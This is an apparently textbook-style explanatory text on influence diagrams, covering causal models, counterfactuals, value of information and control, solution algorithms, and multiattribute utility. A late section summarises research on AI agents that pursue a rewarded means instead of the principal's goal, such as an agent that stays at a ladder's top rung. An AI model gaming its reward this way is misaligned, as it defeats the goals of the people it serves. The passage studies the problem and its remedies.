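| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | 0.21 | 0.103 | 0 |
| Never recovers | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | 0.51 | 0.403 | 0.30 |

Treatment and Disposition together determine whether the patient recovers, so Recovery becomes a double oval. Treatment has no arc to Disposition, because the doctor's choice doesn't change what kind of patient this is.

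The last three columns give three possible sets of probabilities for Disposition that all fit the recovery rates. The "helped" and "always recovers" rows must add up to 0.49, and the "harmed" and "always recovers" rows to 0.21. Since all four rows must add up to 1, one number remains free. The middle column fixes it by assuming that a patient's outcome with treatment is independent of their outcome without it.

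With a diagram in canonical form, an analyst can ask whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway. The analyst draws a second copy of Treatment and Recovery for the imagined case and connects it to the same Disposition node. Since the patient recovered, they must have been either helped by the treatment or certain to recover. The probability that they would have recovered untreated is therefore the "always recovers" entry divided by 0.49, which is about 0.43, 0.21 or 0 in the three columns. The ordinary diagram can't be used to answer this question because nothing in it stays fixed between the two cases.

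The drawback is a larger table. With c outcomes and a options there can be cᵃ dispositions, so ten treatments and two outcomes would give 1,024.

### Pearl's interventions and Dawid's regime nodes

Pearl's causal models give every chance node an intervention, which is either idle or sets the node to a chosen value. Each node x obeys a structural equation:

x = f(parents of x, intervention on x, ε)

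where ε is a random disturbance. When the intervention is idle, the parents and the disturbance determine x. When it sets a value, x takes that value regardless, and every other node keeps its own equation. Sending the parcel by helicopter sets Arrival to "on time" and leaves Traffic alone, which is the right prediction for Traffic → Arrival.

Heckerman and Shachter show that Pearl's model is a special case of canonical form, with the disturbances as mapping variables. They object that Pearl treats a clean intervention as a basic notion, when recognising one already requires causal knowledge. For example, making a person wealthy with money the recipient knows is stolen would, for most people, affect happiness directly as well as through wealth, so it isn't a clean intervention on wealth. Two interventions may also be incompatible. With gas in a cylinder, an experimenter can set the pressure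 by putting weights on a movable lid or set the volume by fixing the lid in place, but can't do both at once.

Philip Dawid, a statistician, represents interventions without disturbances or dispositions. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, sets out the reasoning behind diagrams that he introduced in 2002. They contain a square regime node F with three settings in the treatment example: give the treatment, withhold it, or leave the choice to whoever normally makes it. F has an arc to Treatment. If it has no arc to Recovery, then

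P(recovery | treatment, F) = P(recovery | treatment)

so the recovery rate among treated patients is the same whether an experimenter imposed the treatment or their own doctors chose it. Hospital records can then take the place of an experiment. The assumption fails if doctors mostly treat the sickest patients, because treated patients in the records would do worse than patients treated by order.

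A regime node also distinguishes the two delivery diagrams. Let F be the choice between leaving Arrival alone and forcing it to be on time. In F → Arrival ← Traffic, F is irrelevant to Traffic, so forcing a punctual arrival leaves the chance of light traffic at 0.75. In F → Arrival → Traffic, F is irrelevant to Traffic once Arrival is known, so the chance of light traffic would be 0.964 whether or not the punctual arrival was forced. Using a helicopter to force punctual arrivals for a few weeks, and recording how often traffic was light, could show which diagram is right.

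Dawid holds that the arrows in such a graph have no causal meaning beyond the irrelevance relations involving regime nodes. He regards Pearl's causal graphs as diagrams of the same kind, in which every variable has a regime node that is usually not drawn. He finds the omission confusing because the graph then looks exactly like one that represents only relevance.

### The dispute over counterfactuals

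Both Pearl's interventions and Dawid's regime nodes can predict what a treatment would do to a new patient. They differ over counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Pearl's structural equations can express that question, but Dawid deliberately leaves it out of his diagrams.

Dawid and Senn call basing treatment decisions on counterfactuals "dangerously misguided". A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient and compare the results, so a trial of any size would look the same under all three columns of the disposition table. The recovery rates alone show only that between 28% and 49% of patients are helped and between 0% and 21% are harmed. Extra information about patients can narrow these ranges, and in special cases the figures become exact. For instance, if no untreated patient ever recovered, nobody could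 be harmed and exactly 49% would be helped. Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient has a fixed disposition unless the universe is deterministic. Even if there is one, they argue, the doctor doesn't need to know it, because treating everyone gives the most recoveries.

That last argument assumes that only recoveries count. A principal might think it worse to harm a patient than to fail to help one. Suppose harming one patient counts three times as much as helping one. The net value of treating a patient is then the "helped" probability minus three times the "harmed" probability, which is 0.28 in the first column, about 0.07 in the second and −0.14 in the third. The right decision depends on which column is true, and the trial data aren't enough to determine that. Dawid and Senn would object that withholding treatment means 28 fewer recoveries per hundred patients, whichever column is true.

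Other critics argue that such preferences are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil point out that a similar rule can favour a game of Russian roulette with a 5/6 chance of survival over one with a 6/7 chance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same preference looks reasonable, with the same numbers, for a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail. If the outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of defendants but leads to rearrest for about 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge may give more weight to the harm that the state causes. Koch and colleagues prove that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility when defined over everything that could have happened, though they can violate the axioms when defined only over what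 did happen.

This proof answers the charge of incoherence, but the missing data are still a problem. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier result that data can determine a utility's expected value only if the utility is additive, meaning that it scores the outcome under each option separately and adds up the scores. A utility that counts help and harm equally is additive and gives 0.28 in every column, but a principal who wants to count harm three times as much needs a further assumption about dispositions, because that utility isn't additive.

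Counterfactuals are also useful to people who care only about recoveries. A doctor can't observe a patient's recovery before deciding on treatment, but a test might reveal something about the patient's disposition. With a perfect test, the doctor could treat everyone except those whom treatment would harm, and the only patients who didn't recover would be those who never recover with or without treatment. The recovery rates in the three columns would be 49%, about 60% and 70%, compared with 49% from treating everyone. A perfect test would therefore add between 0 and 21 recoveries per hundred patients, and no real test could add more. Dawid and Senn's method can value a real test without counterfactuals, because an experiment can measure how patients with each test result do with and without treatment.

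## Finding the best policy and the value of information

To value a test or other observation, an analyst compares the decision maker's highest expected utility with and without it. Each figure comes from solving an influence diagram, which means finding the policy with the highest expected utility. For the delivery vehicle, there are at most four policies, so the analyst could try them all, but this soon becomes impossible in larger problems. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a single decision with ten options and four observations that can each take three values. That gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations of observations, and therefore 10⁸¹ policies.

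The usual method works backwards from the last decision, as in a decision tree. For each set of observations possible at that decision, the analyst averages each option's utility over whatever is still unknown and picks the option with the highest average. The analyst then moves to the decision before. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, credits the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with calling this "averaging out and folding back".

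### Removing nodes one at a time

At first, analysts used influence diagrams only to set a problem up, then converted them into trees to solve them. Scott Olmsted's doctoral dissertation at Stanford in 1983 was the first work to solve the diagram directly. Shachter gave Olmsted's technique a sound mathematical footing and published it in 1986 in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*. The algorithm shrinks the diagram until only a value node remains, which then contains the best attainable expected utility. In Shachter's later restatement, the main operations are these:

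- Delete any barren node, meaning a chance or decision node with no children. It can't affect the total value.
- Remove a chance node X whose only child is a value node by taking the expectation. The new value function is Σₓ P(x | pa(x)) · V(x, …), and the value node inherits X's parents.
- Remove a decision node D whose only child is a value node by maximising. The new value function is max over d of V(d, …). This step requires the decision maker to know all the value node's other parents when choosing. The analyst records the best option for each of their states, which gives the policy.
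- If a chance node has an arc to another chance node, reverse that arc with Bayes' rule before removing the first node. Each node inherits the other's parents. The reversal isn't allowed if a second directed path connects the two nodes, because it would create a cycle.

A diagram with several value nodes needs one more operation, which merges two of them by adding their functions. Shachter advises delaying this merge as long as possible, since the merged node usually has more parents and a bigger table.

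The second version of the delivery problem, in which the vehicle sees the traffic before it chooses a route, takes four steps:

1. Remove Condition. A punctual parcel is worth 100 if intact and nothing if broken, so its average value is 99 by motorway and 70 by the back road. For a late parcel, the averages are 59.4 and 42.
2. Remove Arrival. On the motorway, the expected utility is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59.4 = 95.04 in light traffic and 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 59.4 = 63.36 in heavy traffic. On the back road it is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 42 = 68.6 either way.
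3. Remove Route. The motorway is best in light traffic (95.04) and the back road in heavy traffic (68.6 against 63.36).
4. Remove Traffic. The result is 0.75 × 95.04 + 0.25 × 68.6 = 88.43.

If the vehicle can't see the traffic, the analyst has to reverse the last two steps and average over Traffic before choosing a route. The principal's expected utility is then 0.75 × 95.04 + 0.25 × 63.36 = 87.12 for the motorway and 68.6 for the back road, so the vehicle should always take the motorway. No agent driving the vehicle could achieve an expected utility for the principal above 88.43 with the traffic report or 87.12 without it.

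### The value of information

The value of information is the gain in the best attainable expected utility from observing a quantity before deciding. For the traffic report it is 88.43 − 87.12 = 1.31. In the graph, the two cases differ only by the arc from Traffic to Route, and in the calculation only by the order of averaging and maximising:

VOI = Σₜ P(t) · max over r of V(r, t) − max over r of Σₜ P(t) · V(r, t)

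The difference is never negative for someone deciding on their own behalf, because they can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if they would choose the same option whatever they observed. Here the report is useful only in heavy traffic, which happens a quarter of the time, and it then improves the result by 68.6 − 63.36 = 5.24.

The report in this example is always right. Decision analysts call the value of such perfect information the value of clairvoyance, and no less reliable source can be worth more. Suppose the vehicle hears a radio report that is right 80% of the time, whichever state the traffic is in. The diagram now has the arcs Traffic → Report → Route, and to solve it the analyst must reverse the arc from Traffic to Report. The probability of a report of heavy traffic is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and given that report, the probability that traffic is heavy is 0.2 /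 0.35, or about 0.57. The motorway's expected utility is then about 76.9, compared with 68.6 for the back road. The vehicle should take the motorway whichever report it hears, so the report has no value.

The radio is worth listening to only if it is right at least about 94% of the time. At 95%, a report of heavy traffic lowers the motorway's expected utility to 67.68, which is 0.92 below the back road's. The vehicle hears such a report on 27.5% of trips and gains 0.92 each time by taking the back road, so the radio's value is about 0.25 per trip.

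Shenoy's worked example shows that an apparently useful observation can add little. A physician sees whether a patient has a symptom and then decides whether to treat a disease, with outcomes rated on a utility scale from 0 to 10. The best policy is to treat only patients with the symptom, which gives an expected utility of 7.988. Without seeing the symptom, the physician could treat nobody and expect 7.94, so the observation is worth only about 0.05. Knowing for certain whether the patient had the underlying pathological state would be worth 1.34.

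When utility is measured in money, as in the reactor problem, the difference is the most the company should pay for the information. Testing the advanced reactor's components raises expected profit from $7.76 billion to $9.13 billion before the cost of the test. The information is therefore worth $1.37 billion, and the company pays $1 billion for it. If the company could know in advance how an advanced reactor would turn out, it would build the advanced reactor in the 66% of cases where that design would succeed and a conventional reactor otherwise. That would raise expected profit to about $10.56 billion, so no test of the advanced design can be worth more than about $2.8 billion.

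The value of knowing something before making a decision can't be calculated if the decision affects it. For example, an oil prospector can calculate the value of knowing in advance how much oil is in the ground, but not the value of knowing the cost of drilling, because that cost depends on whether the prospector drills. Shachter's solution is canonical form, which gives a separate node to what drilling would cost if it took place. The decision doesn't affect this node, so the prospector can calculate the value of knowing it in advance.

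### The value of control

The value of control is the gain from choosing a quantity's state instead of leaving it to chance. Shachter's construction deletes the arcs into a chance node and turns the node into a decision, which gives the right answer only if the arcs around it are causal. Starting from the delivery problem without a traffic report, the results are as follows:

| Quantity controlled | State chosen | Best route | Expected utility | Value of control |
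|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Light | Motorway | 95.04 | 7.92 |
| Condition | Intact | Back road | 98 | 10.88 |
| Arrival | On time | Motorway | 99 | 11.88 |

Controlling the traffic is worth six times as much as knowing about it. Controlling the parcel's condition, perhaps with unbreakable packaging, also changes the best route, because the rough road can no longer damage the parcel.

The radio report, like the demand forecast in Shachter and Heckerman's example, is useful only as information. Fixing the 95% reliable report at "light" would lower the vehicle's expected utility from about 87.37 to 87.12. Making the report always match the traffic would instead raise it to 88.43, so this fuller control over the report is worth about 1.06.

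### Observations that never matter

Some observations have no value whatever the probabilities and utilities are, and we can identify them from the graph alone. Suppose the vehicle can observe both the traffic and the radio report. The report depends only on the traffic, so it adds nothing once the vehicle has observed the traffic.

In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013) give a general test for whether a decision d needs an observation n. The observation is non-requisite if d and its other parents d-separate n from every value node that is a descendant of d. The analyst can then delete the arc from n to d without lowering the maximum expected utility. Deleting one arc can make other observations non-requisite, so the analyst should start with the last decision and work back to the first.

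Mauá and colleagues illustrate the test with a game in which players take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one, and try to leave it empty at the end. If each player knows how many balls are in the urn, the previous player's move is non-requisite. Shachter makes the same point about Markov decision processes, which are models of repeated choice in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The decision maker may remember the whole history but needs only the current state.

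An observation that the test doesn't rule out may still be worthless. When the vehicle can't see the traffic, the radio report is requisite according to the graph because a more accurate report would be useful, but with these particular numbers a report that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing. The test also assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility. Terho and colleagues warn that someone with a different goal, such as getting the best average over the worst 20% of outcomes or limiting the probability of a bad result, may need an observation that the test rules out.

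### What determines the cost

Every order of removal that respects what the decision maker knows at each decision gives the same answer, but some orders need more arithmetic. Shenoy counts 49 operations for solving the physician's problem by arc reversal and 59 for the decision tree. Eight of the 49 are divisions needed only to keep the diagram valid after each reversal, and later multiplications cancel them.

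Variable elimination avoids this waste by averaging and maximising over tables of numbers without restoring a valid influence diagram after each step. Junction-tree methods group the quantities into overlapping clusters, arrange the clusters as a tree and pass summary tables between neighbours.

In a junction tree, the table for the largest cluster requires the most computation. If every quantity has k states and the largest cluster contains c quantities, that table has kᶜ entries. The treewidth of a diagram is the smallest possible value of c − 1, and it measures how far the graph is from being a tree. Solving the delivery problem never requires more than three quantities in one table, so its treewidth is 2. Low treewidth can make a diagram with hundreds of nodes easy to solve, but a much smaller diagram may be impractical to solve if it is densely connected.

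Deleting non-requisite arcs can considerably reduce the computation required. In an example with four decisions, the largest cluster has four variables under Nilsson and Lauritzen's method and six under an earlier junction-tree method. With ten states per variable, the largest table would have 10,000 entries instead of a million.

No known method is fast on every diagram. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) notes that inference is NP-hard in both belief networks and influence diagrams, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that have no known fast solution.

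### Decision makers with limited memory

Working backwards depends on the no-forgetting rule. A decision maker who remembers everything can choose the best last step in each situation without considering which policy led there. A pig breeder who keeps no records can't do this, because how likely a pig is to be ill after a positive test depends on whether the breeder treated pigs with positive tests in earlier months. The best policy for the last month and the best policies for the earlier months therefore depend on each other.

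But with perfect memory, the breeder's policy for the twelfth month would need more than eight million entries. In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson proposed limited-memory influence diagrams, in which the informational arcs show everything the decision maker knows. The analyst looks for the best strategy, which is a set of policies, one for each decision.

Teams can also have practical reasons to limit memory. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005) point out in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* that keeping full records may be impractical and that a team may prefer to give some members simple instructions.

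Lauritzen and Nilsson's method for these diagrams is single policy updating. It starts with a policy for every decision, which may be to choose at random. It then finds the best policy for one decision while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for each decision in turn. Expected utility never falls from one update to the next, and the method stops when no change to a single policy would raise it.

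In some diagrams, which Nilsson and Lauritzen call soluble, an analyst can find the best strategy by optimizing each decision once, in the right order. The analyst starts with a decision whose best policy is the same whatever the other policies are. This is guaranteed if the decision and its parents d-separate the value nodes downstream of it from all the other decisions and their parents. The analyst fixes that policy, treats the decision as a chance node and looks for the next decision that meets the condition. Every standard influence diagram with no-forgetting is soluble, and in that case the method amounts to working backwards from the last decision.

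In other diagrams, single policy updating can stop at a local optimum, where no change to one policy helps but changing two at once would. Suppose two vans each carry half of a machine to a site with a north gate and a south gate, and the drivers can't communicate. The delivery is worth 100 if both vans go to the north gate, 60 if both go to the south gate and nothing if they separate. If both vans start with a policy of going south, the method stops at 60 instead of reaching 100, because redirecting either van alone would lower the value to 0.

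Starting with random choices solves this case, because a van whose partner is equally likely to go either way expects 50 from going north and 30 from going south. But the random start fails if the delivery is worth 50 when the first van goes south and the second goes north. The first van then expects 55 from going south and 50 from going north, so it goes south, the second van follows it, and the method again stops at a policy worth 60. If the second driver could see which gate the first had chosen, working backwards would find the policy worth 100.

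The limitation affects widely used software. According to Terho and colleagues, the default algorithm in the commercial program Hugin works this way and may miss the best strategy in some limited-memory diagrams. The default algorithm in another program, GeNIe, assumes perfect memory.

### Why forgetting can make a problem harder

Removing memory leaves fewer strategies to choose from, but it can make the best one harder to find. A breeder without records has four policies for each month, so three months give 4³ = 64 strategies, which a computer can check one by one. Three years give 4³⁶, or nearly 5 × 10²¹, which is too many to check this way, and without records the shortcut of working backwards from the last month is no longer available.

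Mauá and colleagues proved that the difficulty arises even in very simple graphs. Deciding whether any strategy has an expected utility above a given value is NP-complete even for diagrams that have treewidth 2, at most three states per variable, and no loops when the arrows' direction is ignored. The proof uses a version of the urn game in which the players know neither the number of balls nor each other's moves, and shows that a fast method for solving such games would also solve the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Calculating the expected utility of a given strategy is easy in these graphs, so the difficulty comes from searching for a good strategy.

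Accepting a good strategy instead of the best one makes the problem easier only in some cases. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) show in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* that if variables can have any number of states, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any reasonable factor of the best, unless P = NP. Single policy updating therefore has no useful worst-case guarantee, however well it does on typical problems. But if both the treewidth and the number of states are bounded, there is a method that gets as close to the best as the user wants, say within 1%, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required.

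Exact methods can still solve many problems of practical size. The 2011 algorithm by Mauá and colleagues builds strategies piece by piece and discards any partial strategy that another one dominates, since completing it could not give a better result. It solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies. Khaled and Hansen (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, convert the diagram into a decision graph much smaller than the equivalent tree. They then search the graph by branch and bound, which skips branches that can't beat the best strategy found so far.

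A more recent approach uses general-purpose optimisation software. Terho and colleagues (2026) represent each entry in a policy as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Earlier work by Ahti Salo and others needed another variable for every possible scenario. Terho and colleagues combine all scenarios that share the same decisions and the same observations by the decision maker, because no policy can treat them differently.

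One test problem is about inspecting and maintaining a turbine, with nine uncertain quantities and two decisions that have three options each. With six states per quantity, there are about 91 million scenarios but only about 70,000 groups. The new formulation solved all 50 random instances of this size in an average of about 18 minutes each, with 16 GB of memory. A formulation based on junction trees solved only 10 of 50 instances with four states per quantity and ran out of memory with five.

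The advantage depends on the problem's structure. The junction-tree version does very well on problems that repeat the same pattern in every period, such as the pig breeder's, and it is also more efficient when an oil prospector orders tests one after another. When the prospector chooses all the tests at the start, the new formulation solved problems with seven tests in under two minutes on average. It ran out of memory with eight because its size still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed quantities.

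## Stating an objective as attributes and a value node

Solving an influence diagram gives the best policy for whatever numbers are in the value node, and those numbers have to come from the decision maker. Ralph Keeney, who helped develop the theory of utility over several attributes, calls getting these numbers the weakest link in applying decision analysis to problems with several objectives (*Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, 1975).

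### Fundamental and means objectives

An analyst starts by asking what the decision maker wants and why. Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for oil and gas engineers, separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve a fundamental one. For a new pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Fewer accidents are a means to avoiding deaths and environmental damage. The analyst can stop asking why at that point, because avoiding these harms matters to people in itself.

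Only fundamental objectives belong in the value node. If an analyst scored pipeline designs on both safety procedures and deaths, the procedures would count twice, once directly and once through the deaths they prevent.

Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives a way to tell whether someone values a quantity directly or only as part of another. The example compares two houses that have the same total cost and differ only in how much of it is maintenance. A buyer who is indifferent between them cares about maintenance costs only as part of the total. A buyer who would enjoy telling friends about the low maintenance bills cares about them directly, so they are a separate attribute for that buyer.

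The distinction between ends and means is easy to draw in chess, an example used in *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025). The player wants to win and protects the queen only for that purpose, so the right reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Elsewhere, the distinction can depend on whose decision it is. According to an online summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision can be a means in another. A courier company may treat punctuality as an end, while the recipient wants the parcel on time only so that a factory can reopen.

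People are also bad at listing what they want. According to Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, people often miss up to half of the objectives they later recognise as important, even in decisions with serious consequences for themselves. Keeney adds that the missed objectives matter about as much as the listed ones. He recommends that the decision maker write a wish list, double its length, and then look for more objectives by asking what is good or bad about particular options. When several people have a stake, each should do this alone first, because people in a group tend to anchor on each other's ideas.

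### The clairvoyance test

Each fundamental objective needs an attribute, a scale that measures how well an outcome achieves it. In an influence diagram, the attributes are the parents of the value node.

Decision analysts check the definition of an attribute by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but makes no judgments. The definition passes if the clairvoyant could report the attribute's value without asking what the definition means. "The parcel arrives on time" fails because it leaves open whether a parcel left with a neighbour at 4:58 counts. "Somebody at the delivery address signs for the parcel before 5 p.m. on the agreed day" is much better.

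Vague definitions make the calculation unreliable. Suppose an expert estimates a 0.9 chance of punctual arrival, counting parcels left with neighbours, while the principal assigns punctual arrival a utility of 100 without counting them. The probability and the utility then refer to different events, so their product is meaningless.

An attribute can pass the clairvoyance test and still be a poor choice. A clairvoyant could report how many minutes the van's engine ran, but the recipient doesn't care about that. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) lists five desirable properties: an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The clairvoyance test mostly checks whether an attribute is unambiguous.

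### What a utility of 60 means

To find the utility of an outcome, the analyst asks the decision maker to compare it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The delivery principal's utility of 60 for a late but intact parcel means the principal is indifferent between that parcel and a gamble with a 60% chance of an on-time, intact parcel and a 40% chance of a broken one.

Abbas derives expected utility from five rules proposed by Howard:

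1. Describe each option by its possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. Rank the outcomes from best to worst. Ties are allowed, but cycles aren't.
3. For any outcome between two others, state the gamble between those two that would be equally good.
4. Treat an outcome and its equivalent gamble as interchangeable wherever they occur.
5. Between two gambles with the same two prizes, choose the one with the higher chance of the better prize.

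Anyone who follows these rules can replace every outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. Each option then becomes a chance of the best outcome, and that chance, as a percentage, is its expected utility. The back road, at 68.6, is as good as a gamble with a 68.6% chance of a perfect delivery and a 31.4% chance of a broken parcel.

The rules work for any number of attributes, but asking about every outcome separately soon becomes impractical. Ten attributes with four levels each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

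### Additive and multiplicative utility

Analysts avoid most of these questions by checking whether the decision maker's preferences have a simple structure. Let uᵢ be a utility function for attribute i alone, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and let kᵢ be the utility of an outcome that is best on attribute i and worst on all the others. The additive form is

u(x) = Σ kᵢ · uᵢ(xᵢ), with Σ kᵢ = 1

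and the multiplicative form is

1 + k · u(x) = ∏ (1 + k · kᵢ · uᵢ(xᵢ))

where k is a nonzero constant that makes u equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. Either form reduces the million questions to about thirty: ten constants, and two intermediate levels for each of the ten attributes.

Both forms depend on utility independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the decision maker's preferences among gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on the levels of the others. Keeney shows that if there are two attributes and each is utility independent of the other, the utility function must be additive or multiplicative. With three or more attributes, the same result holds if one attribute is utility independent of the rest and trade-offs between it and any other attribute don't depend on the levels of the remaining ones.

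The additive form also requires additive independence, meaning the decision maker cares about each attribute's own probabilities but not about which levels occur together. If the kᵢ add up to less than 1, k is positive and good levels are worth more in combination than separately. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative and one good level partly makes up for the lack of another.

These conditions are claims about a person, so the analyst has to check them by asking that person. For his doctoral research, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about shortages and blood that passed its legal age limit before use. The nurse had no scientific training, but the interviews went smoothly and confirmed utility independence. Yntema and Klem modelled how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings with different cloud ceilings, visibility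 and remaining fuel. They used a more general formula with eight constants, compared its predictions with the pilots' choices in forty pairs of landings, and found the results satisfactory.

### Why the delivery utilities don't add up

The additive form doesn't fit the delivery principal, who cares about punctuality only if the parcel is intact. One comparison is enough to prove it:

- Gamble A: an even chance of a parcel that is punctual and intact or one that is late and broken. Its expected utility is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50.
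- Gamble B: an even chance of a parcel that is late and intact or one that is punctual and broken. Its expected utility is (60 + 0) / 2 = 30.

In both gambles the parcel has a 50% chance of being punctual and a 50% chance of being intact. Any additive function would therefore give them the same expected value, but the principal prefers A.

Strictly, Keeney's multiplicative form doesn't fit either. It requires the principal to prefer punctuality whatever the parcel's condition, but this principal doesn't care about punctuality when the parcel is broken. If a punctual broken parcel were worth even 5 points, perhaps because the recipient could reorder sooner, the form would fit with k equal to about 11.7.

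An additive function may still be a useful approximation. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2007), in *Practical Value Models*, recommend simplifying when the decision and its purpose allow it. Suppose an analyst gives the delivery principal 60 points for an intact parcel plus 40 for a punctual one. This overrates the back road at 80 instead of 68.6, but it doesn't change the choice of route in either light or heavy traffic. If only 60% of parcels survived the back road, the motorway would be better in heavy traffic, by 63.36 to 58.8. The additive function would still favour the back road, by 74 to 63.4, because it gives 40 points to broken parcels that arrive on time.

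### Several value nodes

A modeller who draws several value nodes is claiming that the utility function is additive. When the claim is true, separate nodes need far fewer table entries than a single node. Suppose a machine can be in any of ten conditions each month and its owner wants to maximise the sum of twelve monthly profits. A single value node with all twelve conditions as parents would need 10¹² entries, while twelve separate nodes would need ten each.

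Tatman and Shachter (1990), in *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams*, introduced super value nodes, which have other value nodes as parents and combine their values. The graph then shows how the utility function splits into parts, and a solution method can work on one part at a time, as dynamic programming does. A super value node can multiply its parents' values as well as add them. In the delivery problem, one value node gives 1 for an intact parcel and 0 for a broken one, another gives 100 for punctual delivery and 60 for late delivery, and the super value node multiplies the two to reproduce the principal's utilities exactly.

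Luque and Díez (2004) found two weaknesses in Tatman and Shachter's algorithm and proposed a new one in *Variable elimination for influence diagrams with super-value nodes*. The older algorithm needs extra divisions when it reverses arcs, and its policies tend to include observations that the decision maker doesn't need.

Super value nodes can also represent a hierarchy of objectives. Shachter draws Keeney's hierarchy for car safety this way and suggests inserting such diagrams into larger decision models.

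### When a means becomes an end

In a causal diagram, a means is a node on a path from the decision to an attribute. Adding an arc from that node to the value node makes the means an attribute too, so the agent will pursue it even when it no longer helps achieve the original attribute.

Suppose someone adds a bonus for taking the motorway because parcels survive better there, even though the utility function already counts that benefit through Condition. If the vehicle can see the traffic, any bonus above 5.24 makes it take the motorway even when traffic is heavy, and the principal's expected utility falls from 88.43 to 87.12. Because the vehicle makes only one choice, a bonus of b points can lower the principal's expected utility by at most b.

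An agent that acts repeatedly may be able to collect the bonus again and again. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse an environment with three states, in which the agent can try to move on or stay put:

| State | Principal's utility per step | What happens if the agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the means with a small probability ε, otherwise remains |
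| Means | −1 | Reaches the end |
| End | M, a large number | Returns to the common state |

The agent can stay in the common state or at the means indefinitely, but it can't stay at the end. The best policy is always to move, which gives the principal an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 9.8. The worst policy is to reach the means and stay there, which gives an average of −1 per step.

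Now suppose the agent's reward equals the principal's utility except at the means, where it is M/20, or 50 in this example. An agent that always moves earns an average reward of about 10.3, while one that stays at the means earns 50, so the agent stays, which is the worst possible result for the principal. Although 50 is much less than 1,000, it is about five times what the best policy earns on average. Any reward above about 9.9 at the means would have the same effect.

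The paper's main theorem covers rewards that mix the principal's utility r with the long-run value V of being in a state:

reward = (1 − β) · r + β · V

V is high at the means because the end is only one step away. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent will stay at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 1.1% is enough. In their milder example, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, it takes about 13%. The smallest error that keeps the agent at the means therefore depends on how valuable the end is and how rarely the agent can reach it.

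Such a mixture can arise even if nobody decides to reward a means. A common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to their answers. People tend to favour clips that end in a promising state, but the usual method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them by long-run value, the method learns V, apart from a constant.

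Marklund and colleagues connect this result to an agent that Borja Ibarz and others trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which fits the explanation. But the theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of r and V.

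There are safer ways to use information about means. Van Roy describes a model of people's choices that includes the value of the state where a clip ends, so that a system can learn r and V separately. A designer who wants to reward progress can use a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, which preserves the ranking of policies. In the three-state example, this method would add 50 to the agent's reward when the agent reaches the means and subtract 50 when it leaves, with no extra reward for staying there.

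### Can one number hold everything a person values?

Even a utility function that contains only ends assumes that the principal can weigh those ends. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes can't. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make them prefer to emigrate, but for many people it wouldn't.

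Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps. A single utility function can't represent one, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. They suggest alternatives such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities for each outcome. They accept that a single number can be adequate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs.

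A decision analyst can reply that someone has to make the choice anyway. Keeney asks whether it is worth $30 million to reduce the yearly chance of an offshore platform failing from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over thirty years, the money would prevent 0.03 failures on average, or one failure per $1 billion. A company that pays acts as if preventing a failure were worth at least $1 billion, and one that refuses acts as if it were worth no more. Abbas challenges anyone who wants to maximise something other than expected utility to name the rule they would break.

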